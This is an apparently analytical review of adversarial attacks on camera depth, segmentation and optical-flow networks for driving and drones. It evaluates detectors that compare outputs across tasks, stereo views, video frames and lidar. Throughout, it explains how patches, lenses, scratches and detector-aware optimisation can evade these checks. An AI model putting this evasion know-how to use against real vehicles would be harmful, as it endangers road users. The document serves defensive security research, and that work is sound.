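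At strength 16, the detector catches nearly all attacks. At strength 2 on KITTI, it flags attacked images only slightly more often than clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at strength 4 or below can badly fool the network without being detected. They suggest making the network robust to weak perturbations and leaving strong ones to the detector. They also describe all perturbations of strength 8 or more as reliably detected, but on KITTI the detector missed Orthogonal-PGD at strength 8 in 38% of images.

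Gaussian noise triggers the alarm about as often as FGSM does, even though it isn't designed to fool the networks. Noise adds false edges throughout the image, and two of the three comparisons use the image, which is enough for a majority. So the alarm can go off while both outputs are still mostly correct. This matters at night, when cameras produce noisier images.

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, is much harder to detect at the same strength. If each affected pixel changes by 100 steps or more, a strength of 8 affects fewer than one pixel in 150. A small patch also leaves most of the image untouched, and Klingner and colleagues warn that their detector may perform poorly on local attacks, which they did not test.

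It is also unclear how much comparing depth with segmentation contributes to detection. On Cityscapes, a version of the detector for a network that estimates only depth, which compares depth edges only with the image, caught 97% of FGSM attacks at strength 4, while the full detector caught 100%. At strength 2, they caught 35% and 43%. Klingner and colleagues do not report how well comparing the segmentation and depth maps alone detects attacks, although this is the only one of the three comparisons that could show two outputs contradicting each other.

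### Attacks that optimize agreement

The attacks in the table above appear to target segmentation, because the PGD results are identical to those for an attack on segmentation alone. The results for depth come from a separate PGD experiment, in which Klingner and colleagues varied the attacker's goal. The table below again gives detection rates in percent.

| Target of the attack | KITTI, 4 | KITTI, 8 | KITTI, 16 | Cityscapes, 2 | Cityscapes, 4 | Cityscapes, 8 |
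|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 31 | 71 | 96 | 37 | 85 | 100 |
| Depth | 16 | 64 | 100 | 23 | 75 | 100 |
| Both | 26 | 74 | 98 | 39 | 84 | 100 |
| Both, plus agreement (weight 0.01) | 28 | 76 | 99 | 36 | 85 | 99 |
| Both, plus agreement (weight 1) | 28 | 77 | 96 | 38 | 83 | 99 |

Attacks on depth alone are the hardest to detect at moderate strength. At strength 4 on KITTI, 84% of them got through.

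In the last two rows, the attacker knows the detector and tries to keep the outlines consistent by maximizing

$$J_{\text{depth}} + J_{\text{seg}} - \tilde\mu J_{\text{con}} .$$

The extra term made no difference. Klingner and colleagues suggest that ruining both outputs conflicts with keeping them consistent, and conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the detector.

A more likely explanation is that the attack was too weak. A large enough weight on the agreement term should make agreement the main goal and lower the detection rate, though the attack would do less damage. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 had no effect distinguishable from chance, which suggests that the agreement term hardly influenced the perturbation. PGD normally uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel, so a small term rarely changes the step. The attacker also optimized the training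 version of the agreement score, which uses edges in the class probabilities, while the detector uses edges between final classes.

Adding losses together has a known weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, attacked networks that estimate segmentation, depth and surface direction from indoor photographs. When they simply summed the three losses, the attack behaved much like one on segmentation alone, because the gradient for segmentation dominated the sum. They got better results by dividing each task's gradient by its current loss,

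$$\sum_i \frac{\nabla L_i}{L_i},$$

which produced the strongest attack on seven of eight networks. Klingner and colleagues used the plain sum.

Orthogonal-PGD addresses a related problem. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that a weighted sum can spend most of the permitted perturbation on evading the detector while the classifier still gives the right answer, or the reverse. Their attack works on one goal at a time. As long as the classifier is still right, it follows the gradient that fools the classifier, after removing the part that would affect the detector:

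$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\,\nabla g ,$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $g$ the detector's suspicion score. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack lowers $g$ by the same method, taking care not to undo the error. It broke four detectors for image classifiers, leaving each with an AUC below 0.5. Against one of them, the success rate was 100%, where the original evaluation had reported 2% under the same limit on the perturbation.

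Klingner and colleagues' best evidence is therefore that this attack fails against their detector when perturbations are strong, but that evidence is incomplete. They state that the attack "implicitly optimizes" against their detector but do not explain which differentiable version of the detector it used. They also give no separate result for depth, where, unlike in classification, someone has to choose how large the error must be before the attack switches goals.

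They also cite Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), who found in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that attacks become more difficult as the number of target tasks increases. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) later trained 935 networks on combinations of 11 vision tasks for *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. They confirmed the finding only for attacks that limit the total size of the perturbation. Extra tasks did not reliably help against attacks that limit the change at each pixel. With larger encoders, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than a network trained for that task alone.

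### Comparing boxes with masks

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare object detection, which draws a labeled box around each object in a scene, with instance segmentation, which marks each object's pixels. They did not test depth estimation. They suggest combining depth with semantic segmentation, and motion estimation with segmentation, as future work.

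Their detector counts matches. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. With $M$ matches, $N_{\text{det}}$ boxes and $N_{\text{seg}}$ masks, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of $M/N_{\text{det}}$ and $M/N_{\text{seg}}$, which simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}} .$$

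With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 7 matches, for example, $C = 14/18 \approx 0.78$. A score below the threshold raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street images, using PGD with an epsilon of 16/255. When the attack targeted one network of the pair, the AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. The best pairs were networks of similar design. An attack on one also disturbed the other, but their false objects differed in number, location and label.

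They then attacked both networks at once. The joint attack maximizes the sum of the two networks' losses. The consistency-seeking attack maximizes

$$\beta\, L_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)(L_{\text{det}} + L_{\text{seg}}),$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ measures how similar the two networks' preliminary lists of objects are. The table gives each network's mean average precision (mAP), a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, and the average consistency score.

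| Input | Object detection, mAP | Instance segmentation, mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on object detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint attack | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Consistency-seeking attack | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Optimizing for agreement clearly helped the attacker here, raising the consistency score from 0.34 to 0.52 while both networks remained almost useless. This suggests that an attack can ruin two outputs and still make them more consistent with each other, at least for boxes and masks.

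The detector still worked fairly well. The AUC fell as Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$, but it was still 0.95 at $\beta = 0.995$, the largest weight they show. Even so, the detector could miss many attacks in a car that needs few false alarms. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 would mean catching about 75% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and half of them at 1%.

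A better attack could lower the AUC further. Chen and colleagues see room to improve their consistency loss, which compares preliminary lists of objects, while the detector compares final ones. The accuracy figures in the table also match a pair of networks with different backbones, the layers that extract features from the image. Chen and colleagues recommend similar networks based on results for attacks on one network at a time. But an attacker who targets both might find it easier to coordinate the errors of similar networks.

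Another limitation is that these attacks wreck the output for the whole scene, which an attacker seldom needs to do. A score for the whole image can miss an attack that removes only one important object. Suppose a street contains 10 objects, including a van, each with a matching box and mask, so that $C = 1$. If an attack deletes only the van's box, nine matches remain and $C = 18/19 \approx 0.95$, which is above the clean average in the table. If it also deletes the van's mask, $C$ returns to 1.

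Chen and colleagues tested a printed attack, a stop sign with a pattern optimized against the object detector only. As a test car approached from 50 m, the object detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, the segmentation network still found it, and the software logged an alarm. This shows that comparing the two outputs can expose a physical attack on one network. However, the test used only one sign, and its pattern was not designed to fool the segmentation network as well. If there were few other objects in view, the missing box would also have lowered the score much more than on a busy street.

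### False objects that look the same to both tasks

A patch can be designed to make the outputs of two tasks wrong in consistent ways. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, optimized a patch that resembles a manhole cover to make the depth network report an obstacle directly ahead and the segmentation network label the same spot as something a car can't drive over, such as a wall, a person or a vehicle. The planning software would then receive two outputs that support each other.

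They tested the patch on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with Monodepth2 for depth and a separate network, DDRNet, for segmentation. Over its own area, the patch changed the estimated distance by 43% on average and switched the labels of 96% of pixels from road to an obstacle class. A patch optimized only for depth achieved the same 43%, and one optimized only for segmentation achieved the same 96%. Attacking both tasks together therefore didn't weaken the attack on either, contrary to what the work of Mao and colleagues would suggest.

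A real manhole cover has an outline in the image but none in the depth map, because it lies flat on the road. If the fake one gains an outline in both the depth map and the segmentation, the edges in those outputs and the image could agree better around it than around a real cover. The agreement would be imperfect, because the region with a large depth error was 2.3 times the size of the patch and extended toward the bottom of the image, while the segmentation error covered almost exactly the patch. A local check might detect that mismatch, but the attacker could add a penalty for depth errors outside the patch. Suryanto and colleagues did not test any consistency detector, so there is no evidence for either possibility.

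Their attack also works only at very short range. In a simulated approach, it began to affect depth at 2.4 m and segmentation at 2.2 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.4 m in less than 0.2 seconds, which is too little time to brake for the false obstacle. The attack would more easily stop a slow delivery robot.

Averaging over the image also helps the attacker. Suppose a patch affects 5% of the image and reduces the similarity of image and depth edges there from 0.36 to zero. The whole-image average falls only to about 0.34, and ordinary street images probably differ from each other by more than this drop of 0.02. Klingner and colleagues suggest running the detector on separate parts of the image. But 20 independent parts, each with a false positive rate of 5%, would produce at least one false alarm on 64% of clean images. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each part would need a rate of about 0.26%,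 and the detector would miss more attacks at these stricter thresholds.

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked object detection and evaded a check on whether the objects in a single image plausibly belong together, in over 80% of cases in most settings.

These checks can miss errors that appear in both outputs, because both depend on the same pixels. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a board can appear as a person in the segmentation and as a person-shaped surface in the depth map, even if it was not optimized to fool the networks. The outputs agree because the image contains a picture of a person. Detecting the mistake requires information from outside that image, such as another view, a later frame, lidar or radar.

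### Five percent of an hour's driving

Klingner and colleagues chose a false positive rate of 5%, which is usual in research on detectors, because a higher rate would produce too many false alarms in practice. Their system ran at 20 frames per second, or 72,000 frames an hour, so even a 5% rate would produce 3,600 false alarms an hour.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but errors in successive frames are not independent because the frames show nearly the same scene. A low sun or a row of trees that confuses the detector in one frame will usually still be there a tenth of a second later. If errors were independent, the probability of three in a row would be $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or 4.5 false alarms an hour, so the actual rate would be higher.

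If a false alarm in one frame makes a false alarm in the next one 90% likely, and the overall rate is still 5%, the 1,800 alarms an hour come in about 180 runs. Of those runs, 81% last at least three frames, so the car would still get about 146 false warnings an hour.

Waiting also delays detection and misses attacks. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m in that time. The detector caught 62% of frames attacked with Orthogonal-PGD at strength 8 on KITTI. At that rate, any three attacked frames would all trigger it only 24% of the time if misses were independent. If misses were correlated, that figure would be higher, but some attacks would also go undetected for many frames in a row.

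The 5% false positive rate may not hold on the road. Klingner and colleagues set their thresholds on clean validation images and reported detection rates for the same datasets, so they fixed the rate in advance and did not measure it in new conditions. They had only 200 KITTI images for setting the threshold, so 10 images determined it. A night drive with a noisy camera could produce far more than 1,800 false alarms an hour.

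## Can a second view or the next frame expose false depth or flow?

A depth map and a segmentation of one image can share a mistake because both depend on the same pixels. A second camera, or the same camera a moment later, shows the scene from another position, and each point's distance determines how far the point shifts between the two images. A false distance therefore implies a false shift, which software can compare with the real one. This comparison works well for two cameras side by side but poorly for an object straight ahead of a moving car. It can also fail when an attack disturbs the matching between the images, as printed patterns have done with real stereo cameras.

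### Three geometric checks

Suppose two aligned cameras with a focal length $f$ of 720 pixels stand $B = 0.54$ m apart, roughly as in the KITTI recordings. A van at a distance $z$ of 20 m then has a disparity of

$$\frac{fB}{z} = \frac{720 \times 0.54}{20} \approx 19.4 \text{ pixels}.$$

If an attack makes the left camera's depth map put the van at 40 m, the implied disparity is only 9.7 pixels. Software that looks for the van's tail light 9.7 pixels to the left in the other image finds something else there, because the light is another 9.7 pixels further left. Larger depth errors leave larger gaps. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed a car's estimated depth from 20 m to 80 m, which would leave a gap of 14.6 pixels in this geometry.

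The check loses precision with distance. Stereo benchmarks commonly count a disparity as wrong if it is off by more than 3 pixels. With that tolerance, the check would accept any reported distance from about 17 to 24 m for an object at 20 m, and from 41 to 112 m for one at 60 m.

The second check, reprojection, uses two frames from one moving camera. Software turns each pixel $\mathbf{x}$ into a point in space with the help of its estimated depth, applies the camera's movement, and computes where the point should appear in the next frame:

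$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{proj}\big(K\,(z\,R\,K^{-1}\mathbf{x} + T)\big).$$

Here $K$ describes the camera's optics, and $R$ and $T$ are the rotation and translation between the frames. *PTC-Depth* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to carry a depth map forward through a video. If the car drives $t$ metres straight ahead, a static point at depth $z$ and $r$ pixels from the image center moves outward by $rt/(z-t)$ pixels. The table shows this motion for $t = 1$ m.

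| Distance from center (pixels) | Motion at 20 m | Motion at 40 m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 72 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 360 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

The point the car is driving toward stays still in the image at any depth, so the check can't test depth there. A parked van 2 m wide and 20 m straight ahead spans only 72 pixels, so its edges are 36 pixels from the center. The software would have to detect a discrepancy of one pixel at the edges and less between them. After 5 m of driving, the discrepancy at the edges grows to almost 7 pixels, but by then the car has covered a quarter of the distance to the van.

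The standard approximation for small movements, which Han and colleagues also use, explains the difference between the two checks. The horizontal motion of a point at position $x$, measured from the center in units of the focal length, is

$$\dot{x} = \frac{x\,T_z - T_x}{z} + \text{rotation terms that do not contain } z.$$

Moving the camera sideways by $T_x$ shifts every point in the image by an amount that depends on its depth, even at the image center. A stereo pair is equivalent to such a move. Moving the camera forward by $T_z$ produces a depth-dependent shift only away from the center. Rotating the camera in place provides no information about depth.

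The third check is for optical flow and needs no depth. A network computes the flow $F$ from the first frame to the second and the flow $G$ from the second back to the first. Following a point forward and then backward should return it to where it started, so

$$e(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert F(\mathbf{x}) + G(\mathbf{x} + F(\mathbf{x})) \rVert$$

should be close to zero. For a cyclist who moves 10 pixels to the right, the forward flow is +10, the backward flow is −10, and the sum is zero. If an attack damages only the forward flow and reduces it to 2, the sum is about −8 and the check fails.

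But if the attack erases the cyclist's motion in both directions, both flows are zero, so their sum is zero and the check passes. The patch by Ranjan and colleagues, which often erased motion from FlowNetC's output, was at the same place in both frames. Swapping the frames would leave it unchanged, so the attack could well work in both directions. Any other pair of false flows that cancel out would also pass.

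Checking the flow against the camera's movement would expose some of these errors. The image of a house 20 m away and 72 pixels from the center has to shift when the car moves, so zero flow there must be wrong. But a moving cyclist can stay at the same place in the image, so zero flow on her may be correct.

### False alarms from ordinary traffic

Han and colleagues write that computing depth from two frames can fail because of flow errors, moving objects or inaccurate camera motion. The same problems would cause a reprojection check to reject correct depth maps.

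Moving objects can also make false depth pass. Suppose the van at 20 m is driving half as fast as the car behind it. When the car advances 1 m, the gap shrinks by only 0.5 m. A point on the van 72 pixels from the center then moves by $72 \times 0.5/19.5 \approx 1.8$ pixels, exactly as it would on a parked van at 40 m, so the false depth of 40 m passes and the correct depth of 20 m fails. If both vehicles drive at the same speed, the van does not move in the image, and every finite depth fails.

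Han and colleagues use RANSAC to exclude moving objects when they estimate the camera's motion. RANSAC repeatedly calculates the motion from a small random sample of flow vectors and keeps the estimate that fits the most vectors. The vectors that don't fit are outliers. An attack detector could ignore them too, which would prevent most false alarms from traffic, but it would then miss false depth on moving vehicles and pedestrians, the objects an attacker is most likely to target. Two synchronized cameras avoid this problem because they record the van at the same instant.

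Stereo matching fails at the edges of objects where one camera sees background that the other can't. With the van at 20 m in front of a house at 40 m, a strip of the house 9.7 pixels wide is visible to only one camera, so there are no matching pixels to confirm its correct depth. Matching can also fail on thin structures and plain surfaces, according to *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*. The forward-backward check has a similar problem, because a point that disappears behind the van has no correct match in the next frame. A detector that ignores these strips can miss false depth around the outlines of objects.

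Errors in the estimated camera motion affect the whole image. At a focal length of 720 pixels, a 0.15° error in the car's change of direction shifts the predicted position of every point near the center by 1.9 pixels. Doubling the depth of the point at 72 pixels in the table causes the same discrepancy. Han and colleagues use wheel sensors or GPS to measure the distance traveled, and report that these are not perfectly synchronized with the camera.

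They judge how reliable each match is by its Sampson residual, which measures whether two matched pixels could show the same static point, given the camera's movement. The residual can be calculated before the depth is known, but it stays small for a match anywhere along a certain line in the image. When the car drives straight ahead, that line runs outward from the center. If an attack reduces the flow of a static point from 3.8 to 1.8 pixels without changing its direction, the residual remains small and the point appears to be at 40 m.

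### Tampering with one camera

A second view should be most useful when the attacker has altered only one of the cameras. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, mounted a small lens a few centimetres in front of the victim's camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller, so the depth network puts them farther away. A convex lens does the opposite in the arrangement that proved practical. For an object much farther away than the lens, their equations reduce to approximately

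$$\frac{z'}{z} \approx 1 + \frac{d_b}{|F_a|} \;\text{(concave)}, \qquad \frac{z'}{z} \approx 1 - \frac{d_b}{F_a} \;\text{(convex)},$$

where $z'$ is the expected false depth, $d_b$ the gap between the two lenses, and $F_a$ the focal length of the added lens. With a focal length of 20 cm and a gap of 5 cm, a van at 20 m should appear at 25 m or 15 m. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network because the change in size affects any network that infers distance from size.

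Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on a smartphone and on a prototype self-driving car. The estimated depth differed from the depth the attacker had calculated by an average of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. A low error rate here means that the attacker had good control, not that the estimate was close to the true depth. Simulations in the extended paper, Zhou, Yan and colleagues' *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), show the size of the effect more clearly. Convex lenses chosen to cause the largest error changed a vehicle's estimated depth by 30% to 44%, depending on the network.

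A stereo check should easily detect such a lens. If the lens shrinks the left image to 80% of its size around the center, a tail light 50 pixels below the center appears only 40 pixels below it. Matching points in an aligned stereo pair must lie in the same row, so the 10-row mismatch would reveal the tampering without any depth estimate.

Zhou and colleagues fitted a lens to the middle one of three front cameras, stitched the three images into one panorama and ran Monodepth2 on it. The false depth was still there, which they take as evidence that the attack works on cars with several cameras. But the result shows only that stitching does not remove the distortion. They did not test whether the cameras disagree where their views overlap, and a car that made this comparison might still notice the distortion.

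They also propose detecting the blur that the lens causes. They ran three blur detectors on an image taken through a convex lens, and the blurred area stood out in the output. But moving the lens closer to the camera made the image much sharper, so an attacker could reduce the blur by accepting a smaller depth error. Raindrops on the camera would also trigger such a detector.

He and colleagues, whose attack uses scratches on a camera's lens or cover, came closer to a two-view test, although they were measuring their attack, not building a detector. They mounted two synchronized cameras about 3 cm apart, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover, and compared the distances estimated from each camera's images for an approaching car. The scratches had the strongest effect between 15 and 30 m. In the strongest case, the depth network md4all estimated about 20 m from the clean camera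 and 26 m from the scratched one.

The two cameras' distance estimates also differed when both had clean covers. The average difference stayed within about 1.5% by day, but at night it was 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for a second network, OVM3D, probably because each camera saw the headlights from a slightly different angle. A detector with a 10% threshold would have caught the shift from 20 to 26 m, but the 5.7% difference at night is more than half that threshold. Cameras mounted more than 3 cm apart might produce larger differences.

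The performance of such a detector may also depend on the lighting. With the vehicle standing still, the scratches shifted its estimated distance by 10.7% at one angle of the light by day, and by 16.9% at night when the light came from 15° off the camera's axis. With the vehicle's lights switched off at night, the average shift was only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for OVM3D. An inspection in a dark garage could therefore miss the scratches because the two cameras would agree closely.

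A stereo camera that merges both images into a single depth map does not provide this protection. He and colleagues put a scratched glass cover over one of the two cameras in an Intel RealSense and left the other clean. The depth map showed a continuous surface about 2 m away where the real surface was 21 m away, because the streak disturbed the matching and the clean image did not correct it. To detect the attack, the system would need a separate estimate from the clean camera and an alarm for large differences. He and colleagues leave designing such checks to future work.

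He and colleagues tested several defenses that work on a single image, all with md4all. At night, scratches made to increase the estimated distance raised it by 23.0%. Two programs that remove lens flare reduced this error to 21.5% and 19.6%, but increased the processing time per frame from 15 ms to about 170 and 50 ms, respectively. One of the programs also erased the vehicle's real headlights. Increasing the contrast strengthened the attack that makes the distance seem shorter, which then lowered the estimate by 37.8% instead of 32.4%. Retraining the network on scratched images helped little once He and colleagues optimized new scratches against the retrained network. These scratches still raised the estimated distance by 20.2% or lowered it by 33.5%, depending on the attack's goal.

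Comparing successive frames would not help much either. When the light that triggers the streak comes from the target vehicle, the streak follows that vehicle across the image, so a test for marks that stay in one place, such as dirt on the lens, would miss it. Reprojection cannot establish the vehicle's distance because the vehicle is usually moving.

An attacker with enough time near a parked car to scratch one camera may be able to scratch both. If both depth estimates then shift in the same direction, comparing them won't reveal the attack. An attacker can also target both cameras from a distance. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack on stereo depth that shines two lights at the cameras and makes the system detect an obstacle that is not there.

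### Patterns that both cameras see

A patch on the back of a van 20 m away appears in both images of a stereo pair. If it makes a monocular network estimate 40 m from the left image, it will probably do the same from the right, so comparing the two depth maps is unlikely to expose the error. Comparing either map with the measured disparity should still work, because the patch shifts by 19.4 pixels between the images, which matches its true distance. An attacker who knows about this check has to fool the stereo matching too.

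Repeating patterns can do this. To find the disparity of a pixel at position $x$, a stereo method calculates a matching cost $C(x,d)$ for each possible disparity $d$ and favors the lowest. *DepthVanish* describes what happens on a texture that repeats every $s$ pixels:

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns) \quad \text{for every whole number } n.$$

All these disparities look equally good. Suppose a pattern repeats every 27 cm, half the distance between the cameras in the worked example. At 20 m, one repeat covers 9.7 pixels, so a match that is off by one repeat has a disparity of 9.7 instead of 19.4 pixels and a depth of 40 m. In general, if the pattern repeats every $P$ metres and the match falls $n$ repeats short, the false depth is

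$$z' = \frac{zB}{B - nP}.$$

With $P = B/2$ and $n = 1$, the estimated depth is twice the true depth at every distance. Comparing the images at the false disparity could expose the error only near the pattern's borders, because the rest of the pattern looks the same in both images.

In practice, plain repetition is not enough to mislead a stereo network. *DepthVanish* placed a repeating patch 7 m away in a street image, and the stereo network RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 m. The network may have used the patch's borders to find the right match. Adding regular horizontal gaps between the repeats barely changed the estimate, to 7.2 m, but vertical gaps raised it to 12.7 m and a grid of both raised it to 14.1 m.

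They then optimized the pattern itself to reduce the disparity to zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. Two additional terms favored pure black or white and penalized fine variation, to produce crisp stripes. The patch measured 0.89 by 1.26 m and stood 5 m from the camera in the digital tests. It made the patch's pixels appear far away in 55% of cases on PSMNet, 92% on STTR and 97% on DeepPruner. Patterns from earlier whole-image attacks, which were not designed as patches, reached at most 8% on these networks.

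The average disparity error on STTR was 69 pixels. In the worked example, an object at 5 m has a disparity of 78 pixels, so lowering it by that much would make the object appear about 45 m away. A patch optimized on PSMNet also worked on the other four networks in the study, so switching to another stereo network may not help.

The evidence from real cameras is weaker. The researchers photographed printed patches with an iPhone, moving it 30 cm to the side for the second picture. The patches still appeared too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests, which the researchers blame on changes in lighting and imprecise camera placement. They also pointed an Intel RealSense D435i at patches made for five different networks, and all of them disrupted its depth map, even when rotated. They show the RealSense results as pictures, without error figures, so it is unclear how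 far away the camera placed each patch.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free* found that patches optimized pixel by pixel rarely transfer between the nine stereo networks it tested on KITTI. For each network, the researchers optimized patches to disrupt each of the four stages of stereo matching and tested them on the other eight, giving 72 combinations per stage. Transfer was poor in 61 combinations for patches aimed at the first stage, 66 for the second, and all 72 for the third and fourth.

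PatchHunter builds patches from nine properties, including shape, holes, repetition, brightness and blur, instead of adjusting single pixels. These properties allow about 44,000 designs. A learning program tries designs and uses the resulting errors to choose the next ones, so it does not need the network's gradients. The best designs for all nine networks had many holes, repeated blocks and sharp texture. These features resemble the gaps and repeats that worked in *DepthVanish*, which suggests that stereo networks share a weakness for such patterns.

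The researchers tested PatchHunter in the CARLA simulator and on a small unmanned vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in difficult conditions such as low light, more than 40% of the patch's pixels could be wrong, while the error rate for pixel-optimized patches was close to zero. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. For an object 20 m away, that could mean an estimate of 24 m, so a high error rate means that the matching failed but not necessarily that the object vanished.

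If such a patch fools the stereo matching but not the monocular network, the two depth estimates will differ and trigger the alarm, but the difference won't show which estimate is correct. To avoid the alarm, an attacker would need one print that shifts both estimates to a similar distance. Suryanto and colleagues attacked depth and segmentation together without weakening the attack on either, so such a print may also be possible.

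A third view would make the attack harder. Suppose another camera is 0.2 m from the left one. The pattern that repeats every 27 cm then has a true disparity of 7.2 pixels at 20 m, whereas a false depth of 40 m would require 3.6 pixels. The difference is not a whole number of repeats, so the images will not match at the false depth. The next video frame can also serve as a third view, but only for static objects away from the center of the image.

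### Neighboring frames as attack detectors

AdvIT (2019) uses optical flow to check video frames for attacks. It moves the pixels of earlier frames along the estimated flow to build a substitute for the current frame, runs the same network on both, and flags an attack if the outputs differ. The method suits a whole-image perturbation, which has to match the exact frame. Moving the pixels disrupts the perturbation, so the network's output on the substitute should be closer to normal. AdvIT's tests covered tasks such as segmentation and object detection, but not depth or flow.

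For depth, the same procedure would compare the depth map of the current frame with that of the substitute. A printed patch would move with the van and appear intact in both frames, so the network would make the same error in both. The method also depends on correct flow. If the attack has damaged the flow as well, the substitute can be distorted and trigger detection, or it can preserve the attack and leave it undetected.

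*PAT* (2021) also checks a frame against its neighbors. It trains a detector on transition frames derived from successive frames of ordinary videos. To simulate attacks, it adds random noise of varying strength to some of these transition frames, so training requires no real attacks. The noise roughly resembles a faint perturbation, but not a poster or a streak of light, which is also visible in the neighboring frames.

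Drones provide an older example of a defense for flow itself. Course slides from the University of Padua explain that many drones use a camera pointed at the ground to stay steady. The software is designed on the assumption that the ground is still, so it treats any movement in the picture as drift and corrects for it. Anyone who can make the ground appear to move can therefore influence where the drone flies.

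In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016), Davidson, Wu and colleagues demonstrated an attack on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. They targeted the Lucas-Kanade method, which calculates optical flow without a neural network. As a defense, they proposed combining the flow measurements with RANSAC or a more robust weighted version of it.

How much RANSAC helps depends on how many of the measurements the attacker controls. Suppose a drone tracks 100 points on motionless ground, and an attacker makes 30 of them appear to move by 5 pixels. The average motion is 1.5 pixels, so a drone that relied on the average would correct for drift that had not occurred. RANSAC fits the 70 points that agree on zero motion and discards the other 30. If the attacker controls 60 points, RANSAC estimates a motion of 5 pixels, which is a larger error than the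 average of 3.

An attacker can control most of the tracked points while covering less than half of the ground. Flow software of this kind first selects places that are easy to track, and a sharp pattern on a plain floor offers many of them. Han and colleagues use a version of RANSAC that could reduce this advantage. They divide the image into cells, take the same number of flow vectors from each, and prefer a motion supported in many cells. A pattern that fills a tenth of the image then supplies about a tenth of the vectors, however sharp it is. They introduced the cells to make their camera-motion estimate more accurate, not to stop an attacker.

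Even a successful vote recovers only the camera's motion. This can keep a drone from drifting, because the drone needs only a single number for its movement. But if a car needs the flow at every pixel, the vote won't restore a cyclist's motion after an attack has erased it.

### Smooth depth and correct depth

Many depth networks for video aim for temporal consistency, meaning that an object's estimated depth should not jump from frame to frame. This is different from defending against attacks, because a false depth can also be consistent. If a van stays 20 m away and a patch makes it appear at 40 m in every frame, the estimated depth is smooth but wrong. Smoothing could suppress an attack on a single frame, but it could also preserve a false depth after the attack has ended.

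PTC-Depth by Han and colleagues corrects the depth network with measurements from motion, which goes further than smoothing. The network supplies only relative depth. For each segment of the image, the method uses the flow and the distance the car has traveled to calculate the factor that converts relative depth to metres. If a patch doubled the relative depth of a parked van at the side of the road, the factor for that segment should halve, and the final depth would still be correct.

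This correction could fail for a van straight ahead, where the flow provides little information about depth. When a segment has too few reliable measurements, the method uses one factor for the whole image, and the van's depth would stay doubled.

An attack on the flow could also make the method replace a correct depth from the previous frame with a false one. For each pixel, the method compares the newly measured factor with the one carried over from the previous frame. If they differ by more than chance should allow, it keeps the one with the lower estimated uncertainty. It bases the uncertainty of a new measurement on the Sampson residual, so it treats a false flow vector that points in the right direction as reliable.

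Han and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, and evaluated the method on street scenes, computer-generated scenes and thermal images. Testing whether it also protects a car would require attacking the depth network and the flow together, and including vehicles that are moving or straight ahead.

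## Can lidar or radar expose a false camera depth map?

Software can compare a camera's depth map with distances from lidar, which times the return of a laser pulse, or radar, which uses radio waves. A printed patch can fool every camera that sees it, but ink hardly changes the time a laser pulse takes to reach an object and return. An attacker who can affect only the camera can therefore reduce the disagreement only by making the false depth more accurate, which is an advantage over checks that use cameras alone. The evidence is weaker than this reasoning, because the main experiment compared lidar with stereo depth under glare. Extending its results to monocular networks and printed patches is an inference.

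The comparison also requires a car with lidar or radar. Khan and Hasan (2026) write in *Cross-Modal Phantom* that modern automated vehicles combine several kinds of sensor from Level 3 upward, the level at which a car drives itself under some conditions. But Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the lens attack in 2024, named Tesla's cars with Full Self-Driving as an example of vehicles that get depth mainly from a camera.

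### From range points to an alarm

Engineers first calibrate the sensors by measuring the lidar's position and orientation relative to the camera. An orientation error of 0.5° shifts every projected point by about 6 pixels at a focal length of 720 pixels. This shift is harmless in the middle of a van's rear, but at the van's edge it can place a lidar point from the van on pixels that show the house behind it.

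The two sensors must also measure at nearly the same moment. The lidar used for the KITTI recordings takes about 0.1 seconds to complete a sweep. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves half a metre in that time, which is 36 pixels in the camera image if she is 10 m away. The software therefore has to match each lidar point to the right video frame and correct for movement.

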